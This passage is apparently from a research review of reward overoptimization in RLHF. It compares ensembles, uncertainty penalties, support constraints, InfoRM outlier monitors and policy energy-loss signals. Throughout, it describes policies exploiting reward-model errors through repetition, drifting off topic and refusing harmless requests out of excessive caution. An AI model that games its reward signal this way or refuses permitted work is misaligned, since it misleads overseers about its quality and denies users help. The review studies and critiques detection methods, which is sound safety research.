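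AdvPO kept the gold score from falling in the same setup. It also kept the policy at a small KL divergence from the SFT policy. The PPO baseline had no KL penalty, so the comparison can't show that U did better than an ordinary KL penalty would have.

A second set of experiments used reward models trained on human preferences, with the same KL penalty for every method. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and people judged the pairs where its two verdicts conflicted.

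| Comparison | Dialogue (200 prompts): won / lost | Summaries (100 prompts): won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with U subtracted from each score, against plain PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

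The first row is the cleanest test of U, because nothing else differs between the two policies. On dialogue the penalty won 67 times and lost 54 times, a lead that chance alone would produce about a quarter of the time. The result on summaries is stronger. AdvPO without reference responses lost to the full version on summaries by exactly the same margin as plain PPO did, so much of AdvPO's large lead over plain PPO there probably comes from steering the policy towards good human-chosen summaries rather than from U.

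### Cheaper ensembles and reward distributions

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, train an ensemble of reward models that share one large network, a compromise between a single reward model and several separate ones. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the network and trains a small add-on for each member. Because the members might end up nearly identical, Zhai and colleagues add a training term that pushes them apart. They use the spread in the members' scores as a penalty alongside the usual KL penalty.

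Pushing the members apart makes their disagreement harder to interpret, because it then reflects the strength of the extra term as well as what the data leaves open. The extra term helps only if the members separate more on exploited responses than on good ones. The resulting policies have not been encouraging so far. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AdvPO beat a five-member LoRA ensemble by 65.5% to 19% on dialogue and by 84% to 16% on summaries. Zhang and colleagues implemented the competing ensemble themselves, though they tried two versions and reported the better one.

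Sun and colleagues' Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean μ and a standard deviation σ that represents uncertainty. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over both distributions. Training lowers σ when the model ranks a pair correctly and raises it when the model ranks a pair wrongly. σ therefore reflects how often the labels contradict the model, which is closer to label noise than to ignorance. The training comparisons don't determine σ for a response unlike anything in the data.

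Sun and colleagues don't use σ directly as the penalty, which worked less well in their tests. They define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other responses:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

This measure tends to rate a typical exploited response, one that scores far above everything else, as certain. Suppose the other responses all have μ = 0 and σ = 1. A new response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, while one with μ = 4 and σ = 1 has an overlap of 0.14. With the penalty weight of 10 that Sun and colleagues use, the ordinary response loses 10 points and the high scorer loses 1.4. A larger σ can raise the high scorer's overlap, but never above 0.54.

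Sun and colleagues' tests of the measure don't address this problem. Uncertainty rose as they flipped more of the training labels, peaked when about half were flipped, and then fell, as it should. It was also higher on the five datasets from other domains than on ordinary chat, a difference that the ensemble's spread did not show. But they computed each dataset's figure from overlaps within that dataset, so a high figure may only mean that the reward model gave all the responses in it similar scores. Neither test used responses from an optimized policy.

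The policy trained with this penalty still did better than the ensembles, and its win rate didn't peak until step 960. Sun and colleagues show two examples in which a policy trained against a standard reward model refused harmless requests and the penalized policy did not. The training data included a safety dataset, so refusals were not foreign to it. If these examples are typical, the method may have helped with a flaw that lay close to the data, but it is unclear how the overlap measure would have detected it.

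### What to do with a distribution

Once a reward model outputs a distribution, something has to turn it back into a single number for the policy to maximize. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from a game. An adversary may replace the reward distribution p of a response with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The adversary's best choice is to reweight p by exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. The value of the game is the effective reward:

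r̃ = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a normal distribution this equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β shrinks, so mean optimization and WCO are the two extremes.

The formula also shows that UWO can score a response too low when β is small. The exploited response in the earlier example had scores of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0. With β = 1, its effective reward is 1.04, and the UWO approximation gives 0.6. With β = 0.2, the effective reward is 0.32, but UWO gives −5, far below the ensemble's lowest score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's actual scores could justify a value that low.

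They also derive a second formula from the same ingredients, in which uncertainty raises the reward. If the policy averages over its uncertainty, as in the standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning, the effective reward is β·log E[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution. So a reward model that measures its ignorance perfectly doesn't automatically produce a cautious policy. The caution comes from assuming an adversary, which is sensible when the policy is searching for errors, but this is an assumption about optimization and not something the reward model has learned.

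Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty's coefficient for β, which would leave no λ to tune. For Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with a coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50, but their reported variance curves used λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues say that the two coefficients needn't be equal and that a tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. The 500-fold difference suggests that at least one of these is true. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the variance itself. The paper is theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the effective reward is only as informative as the distribution it starts from.

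### Uncertainty as failure to predict the reward model's features

Yu and colleagues use a different signal in best-of-n. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the policy to predict the features that a frozen reward model computes partway through. They treat the network's prediction error on a new response as uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score. The error should be larger on responses unlike the training examples.

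The predictor was trained only on grade-school maths, then tested on grade-school maths, harder maths and varied reasoning problems. The table shows the accuracy of the response selected from 512 candidates.

| | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder maths | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

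Overoptimization nearly disappeared on grade-school maths, and the combined method's peak of 82.6% was about three points above the reward model's. But on the two harder sets, the penalty alone (middle column) worked better than the combination. This complicates the idea that the penalty works by showing where the reward model can't be trusted, because such a penalty should be most useful together with the reward. The penalty seems to be fairly good at selecting answers by itself, perhaps because a model's most typical answers are more often correct and properly formatted.

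An example from Yu and colleagues suggests the same thing. A wrong answer to a question about laundry had the highest score of 1,000 responses, and the penalty dropped it to 996th place. The answer halved the wrong person's amount of laundry and left out the final line where the prompt asked for the result. Yu and colleagues attribute the high prediction error to the missing line, so the same mistake in the requested format might well have avoided a large penalty. Their predictor also learned what is typical of the policy rather than what the preference data covered, so its success is weaker evidence for the off-support account than it first appears.

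The measure is also sensitive to the predictor's size. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but gave worse final accuracy (78.4–80.2%, against 81.3–82.2% for small ones), because they could also predict the features of unusual responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* derives a penalty of the same form as AdvPO's without training a predictor, using a matrix built from the SFT policy's responses.

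### Measuring support directly

If the off-support account is right, the most direct remedy is to forbid the policy from producing responses outside the support of the preference data, without estimating uncertainty at all. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does almost exactly this. Its reward model has a second output that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the preference data's responses. A token counts as unsupported if this output gives it a probability of 0.0001 or less, and a response counts as unsupported if it contains any such token.

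Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) applies this test inside PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. After an unsupported token, BSPO replaces the target for that estimate with −15, lower than any real value, so the policy learns to avoid the token. Supported tokens keep their normal targets. Dai and colleagues prove that, in the idealized version, the policy converges to the best one that uses only supported tokens.

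Dai and colleagues first checked whether unsupported responses are harder to score. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 pairs for the proxies, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO. They paired responses from the training run with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of the supported pairs, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58–62% of the unsupported pairs. The share of unsupported responses rose during training.

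This is better evidence for the off-support account than a rising variance curve, because it links distance and error in individual responses, and the measure of distance doesn't use the gold scores. But it doesn't separate distance from training step or response length. Unsupported responses were more common late in training, when the policy had had longer to find the proxy's errors, so the proxy might have done worse on late responses of either kind. Longer responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token had a 0.2% chance of being unsupported, 18% of 100-token responses would contain at least one, compared with 63% of 500-token responses. Under plain PPO, responses grew almost to the maximum length. A fairer comparison would match supported and unsupported responses for length and training step.

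The intervention is more convincing. With proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, BSPO's gold score kept rising through training, while most of the other methods overoptimized, including four-member ensembles with UWO and WCO. Staying close to the initial policy doesn't fully explain this, since BSPO's gold score kept rising at KL distances where the scores of policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already started to fall. If errors on supported responses caused most of the damage, confining the policy to those responses shouldn't have helped this much.

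The result also held without a gold model. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare policies at two stages of training. These are win rates against the initial policy:

| | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Still, "supported" here means only that each token is plausible given the ones before it, which is a weak condition on the whole response. The test would probably accept a friendly paragraph that recommends twenty minutes for a soft-boiled egg, and it may reject a correct answer that contains one very unusual name. The threshold can also be too high or too low. Values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked, but the policy improved more slowly at 0.001, perhaps because the test rejected acceptable tokens, and at 0.0000001, perhaps because it let too many bad ones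 through.

Support doesn't make the proxy accurate either. The proxy still ranked about a quarter of the supported pairs wrongly, and BSPO doesn't change those scores. Dai and colleagues say their method assumes a well-trained reward model and doesn't address one that learned the wrong preferences. In their runs, the remaining errors didn't reverse progress within three passes through the prompts, but a longer or stronger search among supported responses could still find them.

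## The view that exploited responses are outliers in the reward model's representation

BSPO looks for improbable tokens, but a response can be strange as a whole without containing any. Before scoring a response, a reward model computes a list of numbers, its representation of the response. If exploited responses sit far from ordinary ones in this representation, a monitor could flag them by position alone. Most of the evidence that exploited responses are outliers comes from InfoRM, a reward model designed to have an unusually simple representation.

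### A reward model with a bottleneck

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts an information bottleneck between the language model that reads a response and the part that scores it. An information bottleneck is a stage in a network that can pass on only a limited amount of information about its input. Similarly, someone who had to guess an essay's mark from five yes-or-no answers would do best to ask about the argument and the evidence, not the font. The bottleneck is meant to make the reward model drop information unrelated to human preference, so that the policy can't exploit it.

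Write X for the responses, Y for the preference label and S for the summary that passes through the bottleneck. InfoRM's objective is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the label. The second penalizes a summary that keeps details of the responses the label doesn't account for, and β sets the size of the penalty.

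Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues train on a bound. An encoder gives each response a mean m and a standard deviation t on each of, typically, 128 coordinates. The summary is a random draw, s = m + t·ε, where ε is standard normal noise. A small decoder network then turns s into a score. The loss for a labelled pair is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + β·[KL(winner) + KL(loser)]

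The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each KL term measures how far a response's distribution of summaries is from pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One coordinate contributes

½·(m² + t² − 1 − log t²)

A coordinate with m = 0 and t = 1 has no penalty and carries no information, because its distribution is the same for every response. One with m = 2 and t = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3 nats. With β = 0.1, the value that worked best, this adds 0.23 to the loss, so the coordinate is worth using only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 0.23.

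The loss also limits the total information the summaries can hold. A reward model that ignored its input would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and no KL cost. A trained one must have a lower loss, so with β = 0.1 its average KL cost can't exceed 6.9 nats per pair, even if it ranks every pair perfectly. That is five bits per response, enough to distinguish 32 equally common kinds. Real preference data is too noisy for perfect ranking, so the actual limit is lower.

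The bound penalises all information about the response, whether or not it is relevant. A feature is kept if it improves label prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, so length can be kept if labellers usually preferred longer answers. In practice the bottleneck seems to help somewhat. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model. InfoRM was about as accurate as the standard model on held-out preference data (73.7% against 73.6% on the helpful part), but more accurate on an unfamiliar benchmark of truthful answers (46.9% against 40.6%). In a gold-reward experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, the gold score kept rising under InfoRM but fell under the standard model.

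### The outliers and the Cluster Separation Index

Testing the claim about outliers requires a way to identify exploited responses. Outside the gold-reward setup there is no gold score to compare with, so Miao and colleagues used GPT-4. Their prompt describes three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. GPT-4 answered yes, no or invalid for each response from the optimized policy.

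They then passed responses from before and after optimization through InfoRM and plotted the summaries with t-SNE, a method that projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. When the policy had trained against a standard reward model, most of the responses that GPT-4 labelled as overoptimized lay far from the SFT policy's responses. This pattern appeared on all sixteen datasets they tried. There were far fewer outliers when the policy had trained against InfoRM.

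To turn the pictures into a number, they defined the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). The first step is to group the optimized policy's responses into clusters by their position in InfoRM's representation and find each cluster's centre. The second is to measure the distance from each centre to the nearest SFT response. The third is to multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results:

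CSI = Σ (cluster size × distance from its centre to the nearest SFT response)

Suppose 90 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT response, and another 10 form a cluster whose centre is 20 from the nearest one. The CSI is (90 × 0.5) + (10 × 20) = 245. If all 100 responses were in the first cluster, it would be 50.

The index works best when exploited responses resemble each other. The clustering method, DBSCAN, leaves scattered points unclustered, and the published pseudocode then treats them all as one more cluster. Outliers on opposite sides of the SFT responses could therefore have a centre in the middle of those responses and add almost nothing to the index.

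During training against a standard reward model, the CSI on a dataset of requests for help jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed low during training against InfoRM. Miao and colleagues point out that the jump coincided with outliers appearing in the plots, but this is almost guaranteed because the CSI measures outliers in the same representation. The CSI would detect overoptimization in time only if it jumped when quality started to fall.

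They also propose stopping training automatically when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of the earlier changes. They acknowledge that the monitoring lags somewhat and requires generating responses to a set of test prompts during training.

### Mahalanobis distance and a test for outliers

The same group published a longer successor in October 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. It replaces the clustering with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the SFT responses vary in each direction:

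D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the SFT responses' summaries and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the summaries have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 5 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A response at (6, 0) is 6 units from the centre, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.2 because SFT responses often vary that much on the first coordinate. A response at (0, 2) is only 2 units from the centre, but its Mahalanobis distance is 20 because SFT responses vary so little on the second.

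The researchers repeated the GPT-4 labelling with policies built on four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and prompts from fifteen datasets. They report that in every combination, the responses GPT-4 flagged had much larger distances than the policy's other responses, which overlapped with the SFT responses. The breadth is impressive, but the evidence consists of many plots. The researchers don't report how many flagged responses a given distance threshold would catch, or how many good ones it would catch by mistake.

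The successor does propose a threshold. It counts a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of SFT responses would be as far out. If the SFT summaries follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With 128 dimensions, a typical SFT response then has a distance of about 11.3, and the threshold is about 13.0. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses beyond the threshold.

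The 1% is how often the test would flag a response from the SFT policy, not the chance that a flagged response is unexploited. A policy that learned to answer much better than the SFT policy could also produce responses that the latter would hardly ever write, and the test alone could not distinguish this from exploitation. The case for treating outliers as exploited therefore depends on the comparison with GPT-4's labels.

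The successor describes two further steps only in footnotes, and both make the 1% hard to interpret. The first applies a "locality-preserving mapping" to the summaries before the test, which the researchers say retains local differences and makes exploited responses easier to distinguish as outliers. This is sensible for a detector, but it means that the MOP partly reflects a transformation chosen to bring out the pattern. The objection applies less to the plots of Mahalanobis distance, which the researchers say they computed in the original representation.

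The second step is a filter that removes the most distant points to make the distribution closer to normal. If the filter removes unusual SFT responses from the reference set, the remaining ones vary less, so other responses look farther away. In one dimension, cutting off a normal distribution at two standard deviations from the mean reduces its standard deviation by 12%. A test that should flag 1% of SFT responses would then flag 2.3%.

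Still, the MOP seems to be useful in practice. When policies were trained against a standard reward model, the MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply, and the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. With InfoRM, the MOP rose late in training at the tested values of β below 0.1, and the best win rate was at 0.1. The MOP and the win rate are separate measurements, so their agreement is better evidence than the agreement between the CSI and the plots.

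They also used the MOP to decide when to stop training against a standard reward model. On two datasets, the resulting Llama2-7B policy had a higher win rate than one trained to the end and did better than one trained with a KL penalty. The comparison doesn't include other stopping rules. Any rule that stopped before the decline would have helped, and tracking the KL divergence or the average response length might have been enough. The two datasets also leave out the prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, on which the group found exploitation most common.

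### Penalizing the distance

If distance marks exploited responses, the policy can be trained to keep that distance small. The successor's information bottleneck latent regularization (IBL) does this by subtracting γ·D(s) from InfoRM's score, and γ = 0.1 worked best. The next table shows the win and loss rates, as judged by GPT-4, of policies trained with InfoRM and IBL against the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

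| | Helpful prompts, against InfoRM alone | Helpful prompts, against InfoRM with a KL penalty | Harmful prompts, against InfoRM alone | Harmful prompts, against InfoRM with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% / 24.2% | 57.0% / 13.0% | 39.2% / 16.3% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% / 20.8% | 62.4% / 16.8% | 43.6% / 17.9% | 32.0% / 26.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% / 19.4% | 50.7% / 15.9% | 42.0% / 20.3% | 33.3% / 27.2% |
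| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% / 28.1% | 51.2% / 17.0% | 34.8% / 19.6% | 31.6% / 27.5% |

IBL improved on InfoRM alone mainly on harmful prompts, where some exploitation remained. But an ordinary KL penalty did nearly as well on those prompts, with IBL's win rate against it only four to six points above its loss rate. On helpful prompts, IBL easily beat the KL penalty, mostly because the KL penalty limited the policy's improvement. Distance in InfoRM's representation therefore seems to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones better than KL divergence does. This is probably the best evidence that the representation contains useful information, and it doesn't depend on GPT-4's labels for exploited responses.

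The researchers also claim that IBL is theoretically equivalent to pessimism, the approach behind AdvPO's lower confidence bound. Their argument assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, but InfoRM's decoder is a small neural network. It also assumes that the responses in the preference data came from the SFT policy, so that the spread of SFT responses can be used to approximate what the comparisons covered. In the main experiments, however, the SFT policy was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the reward model was trained on Anthropic's preference data, whose responses came from other models.

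The derivation also treats the worst case for the policy's average reward as equal to the average of each response's worst case. In general the average of the worst cases is lower, and AdvPO uses this difference to avoid excessive caution. So IBL is at most an approximation to pessimism, and the proof gives little reason to believe that a large distance means an uncertain score, though this is no objection to using the penalty if it works.

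A low MOP under IBL is weak evidence too, for the same reason as UWO's flat variance curve: the training directly rewarded it.

### Whose representation, and distance from what

The results change a great deal with the representation, the reference set and the measure of distance:

| Representation | Reference set | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | SFT responses | Mahalanobis distance | Flagged responses clearly separate |
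| InfoRM | SFT responses | Euclidean or cosine distance | Flagged responses overlap with the rest |
| Standard reward model | SFT responses | Inspection of a plot | Outliers often not flagged responses |
| Standard reward model | Preference data | AdvPO's U | Average rises with the gap between proxy and gold scores |
| Standard reward model | Preference data | Cosine distance | Most damaged policy slightly closer to the data |

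The first three rows come from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the fourth from Zhang and colleagues' tests of AdvPO, and the last from Sahoo and colleagues.

The third row matters most for the claim that exploited responses can be detected from a reward model's representation. In most of the outlier plots, the policy had trained against a standard reward model, but the outliers appeared in InfoRM's representation of the responses. In the standard model's own representation, many outliers were not exploited responses. The group's explanation is that InfoRM's representation is compact and keeps mainly what matters for preference, so responses that depart from human preferences stand out, while a standard model's representation is scattered and complicated. They conclude that the outlier pattern is unique to InfoRM. If so, a developer could not detect the exploitation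 from the representation of the reward model that the policy exploited, and would have to train a second one.

This resembles what Bukharin and colleagues found with ensembles, where one reward model's errors could be detected with another that didn't share them. InfoRM's score depends only on the summary s, so it may well give the outliers low scores, though the plots show only where the responses lie, not how InfoRM scores them. If the scores are low, the distance adds little, because a developer could look for large disagreements between the two models' scores instead.

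The harder test is whether responses that exploit InfoRM are outliers in its own representation. There is little evidence on this because there were few such responses. After training against InfoRM, the researchers found no clear exploitation on helpful prompts and some on harmful prompts, where the exploiting responses deviated only slightly from the SFT responses. They interpret the small deviation as a sign of mild exploitation, but it could also mean that a policy trained against InfoRM learns to exploit errors on responses that are less unusual in InfoRM's representation.

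Compression may not fully explain why InfoRM differs from a standard reward model. Miao and colleagues found the same outliers with three settings of β, and they searched values as low as 0.001. At that value, the limit on the summary rises from five bits per response to 500, which barely restricts it. InfoRM's small number of coordinates may also matter, since a standard 7-billion-parameter model has thousands.

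The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the standard model, because the group relied on a two-dimensional plot for it, while the result within InfoRM depended on using the Mahalanobis distance. AdvPO's U is closely related to a Mahalanobis distance in a standard reward model's last layer, and on average it tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that a standard model's representation contains some of the same information, though it doesn't show that individual exploited responses were outliers. I would therefore treat the claim that only InfoRM shows the pattern as untested.

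Euclidean and cosine distance may fail because exploited responses depart from the SFT responses in directions where SFT responses hardly vary, as in the example with two coordinates. Euclidean distance misses such a small shift because the normal variation in other directions is much larger. The researchers give essentially this reason and checked it on one dataset with one language model.

The earlier CSI rose even though it used Euclidean distance. This need not contradict the later comparison, because CSI measures the distance to the nearest SFT response, while the later comparison measures deviation from the SFT responses as a group. The response at (0, 2) is nearer the centre than many SFT responses are, but it is not close to any of them.

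The reference set matters because the off-support account is about distance from the preference data, while the InfoRM papers measure distance from the SFT policy's responses. The two sets are similar when the SFT policy generated the labelled responses, as in the gold-reward experiments. Miao's group justifies the substitution by saying developers typically build preference data this way, but the group didn't do this in its own main dialogue experiments.

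Excessive refusals could be outliers in the plots even if they resemble responses the reward model was trained on. Half of the preference data concerned harmful requests, and the data probably contained many polite refusals that were preferred to the other answer. A reward model trained on this data could learn that apologizing and declining is good in general. The policy would then refuse harmless questions too, in a style that is rare for the SFT policy but common in the preference data. These refusals would be evidence that the reward model can be wrong about a familiar kind of response.

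Sahoo and colleagues did use preference data as the reference, but their result neither confirms nor refutes the InfoRM finding. They measured cosine distance in an ordinary reward model, and if Miao's group are right, that combination should miss the pattern. Their policies were answering grade-school maths problems, while the reference point was the average of a general chat dataset, so all the responses differed from it in subject. The paper is also inconsistent, since its diagram shows the most restrained policy's responses as out-of-distribution for the reward model, while its measurements put them closer to the training data.

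### What GPT-4 was looking for

The instructions to GPT-4 define exploitation by its symptoms, so responses can be labelled without a gold score, but this favours the responses that are easiest to detect. One example from the successor answers a question about Christmas traditions adequately, then repeatedly wishes the reader a happy holiday season. Another explains what soil suits a cactus, then drifts into advice on moving succulents outdoors. Almost any comparison with the SFT policy's responses would pick these out.

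A warm, tidy paragraph that recommends boiling an egg for twenty minutes has none of the three faults, since it answers the question, doesn't refuse and doesn't repeat itself. GPT-4 would label it normal if GPT-4 followed the instructions, but the reward model might still score it far too high. If a policy produced many such responses, the plots would look just as clean, and the errors would go unnoticed among the responses that overlap with the SFT policy's. The finding that normal responses stay close to the SFT responses therefore doesn't show that the reward model scores responses close to the SFT policy's accurately.

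The group report that people agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time. This supports using the labels to identify repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance. It can't show that these faults make up most of what optimization exploits, because the labels don't take the reward model's score into account. A repetitive response would be labeled overoptimized even if the reward model scored it low.

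The labels also cover only the optimized policy's responses, not the SFT policy's, so it is hard to tell whether the distance indicates exploitation or just bad writing, which the SFT policy must sometimes produce too. Length could also explain the distance, as it could for BSPO's unsupported responses, because repetition makes responses longer.

The InfoRM paper could have avoided most of these problems in its gold-reward experiments by plotting each response's gold score against its distance. Instead, it used the gold scores to compare reward models and GPT-4's labels to study outliers.

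### Signals inside the policy

Others have looked for signs of exploitation in the policy that writes the responses. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured the "energy loss" in the policy's final layer, which is the sum of the absolute values entering the layer minus the same sum for those leaving it, averaged over the response's tokens. Energy loss rose during PPO in all four language models they tested. It rose more for responses that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward model than for the policy's other responses.

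Their explanation is that responses with high energy loss tend to depend less on the prompt, as a generic refusal or a string of good wishes does. They found this relationship in dialogue data. Their theoretical argument for it holds only when energy loss is below a threshold, which they define as the average energy loss. They leave open what happens above it, so the argument doesn't cover responses with unusually high energy loss, which are the ones they want to explain.

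They then penalized the difference between the policy's energy loss and the SFT policy's on the same prompt. On Llama3-8B, the policy trained with this penalty beat one trained against InfoRM by 40% to 21% on helpful prompts and by 48% to 20% on harmful ones. Combining the penalty with InfoRM worked better than InfoRM alone. A signal taken entirely from the policy was therefore at least as useful as InfoRM's bottleneck, although this comparison did not include IBL.

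The penalty also reduced the number of outliers in InfoRM's representation. This shows that the two signals are related, but almost any penalty that ties the policy to the SFT policy should bring its responses closer to the SFT responses. On summaries, the evidence is partly circular. GPT-4 could not reliably identify exploited summaries from simple instructions, so Miao and colleagues used InfoRM's outliers as the labels when they studied energy loss. The link they found between high energy loss and exploitation on that task is therefore agreement between two of their own detectors.

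*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), by a different team, describes another signal of this kind. Its reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper compares the policy's internal states on eight responses that exploited this with its states on eight normal responses, and the two groups differed clearly. This is a small case study, and if all eight exploited responses contained similar apologies, the policy's internal states on them would probably have been similar even if no reward model had scored them.

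The same case study found that the policy's internal states for identical text changed a lot between training steps. A policy-based signal can therefore rise during training because the policy's weights changed, as well as because its responses did. Comparing flagged and unflagged responses from the same trained policy, as the energy loss paper did, avoids this problem. But neither signal directly measures whether exploited responses look unusual to the reward model. A policy's internal states could change greatly as it learned to write confident, ordinary-looking mistakes, while the reward model processed those mistakes just as it does good answers.

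## The view that reward models are confidently wrong together

An ensemble can't expose an exploited response that all its members overrate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such mistakes in ensembles more varied than those of Coste and colleagues, and found several. Their experiments also provide some of the best evidence that reward models disagree.

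### Equal accuracy, different favourites

Eisenstein's team pretrained five models from Google's T5 family of language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of web text used to train them. The team then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article. The team trained the reward models for the first two tasks on human comparisons, and those for news summaries on examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

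Each ensemble has five members. Those in a pretrain ensemble come from five different pretraining runs, while those in a fine-tune ensemble share a pretraining run and differ only in the seed for reward-model training, much like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. For the tasks with human comparisons, the researchers also added a loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each labelled pair towards zero. This discourages the arbitrary offsets that can inflate disagreement.

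On held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and no standard deviation in the study exceeded 1.2 points. But the models often gave their highest scores to different new responses. Given the same 64 summaries of a post, two of the largest reward models scored the same summary highest 26% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 43% of the time if they came from the same run. The rate expected by chance is 1.6%.

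Part of the top summary's high score was specific to the reward model that selected it. On average, one of the largest reward models scored the summary it ranked highest out of 64 2.21 points above a random one. Reward models from the same pretraining run, but with a different fine-tuning seed, gave a gap of 1.96 points, and those from other pretraining runs gave 1.68. Changing the seed therefore removed about a ninth of the apparent gain, while changing the pretraining run removed about a quarter. The remaining 1.68 points are a mix of real quality and errors common to all the reward models, and these comparisons can't separate the two.

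Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers drew five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially under a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. The disagreement view predicts this pattern. But optimization may also make the policy's five summaries more alike, which would make them harder for any two reward models to rank consistently and could explain part of the fall.

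### What a more varied ensemble gains

If the ensemble members make different mistakes, combining them should help, and it did. The next table shows how often responses selected by the 3-billion-parameter reward models beat responses from the SFT policy, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. "Penalized mean" is the mean of the members' scores minus their standard deviation.

| | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
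|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, penalized mean | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, penalized mean | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

On summaries, changing the pretraining run raised the benefit of using an ensemble from 2.0 points to 4.7. But penalizing disagreement made every ensemble in the table slightly worse. The penalty helped only with small reward models on summaries, by a point or less. As in the later studies with large reward models, the benefit came from averaging.

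In reinforcement learning, the ensembles postponed overoptimization without ending it. These are the larger reward model's scores for policies that trained on assistant answers against the smallest reward models:

| | Best score at any KL penalty | Score at the weakest KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, penalized mean | 1.59 | 0.24 |
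| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, penalized mean | 1.70 | 0.64 |

The pretrain ensemble lost far less than a single reward model when the KL penalty was weak, but it still lost about half a point. The disagreement penalty helped the fine-tune ensemble a little and hurt the pretrain ensemble. Small differences here could be due to chance.

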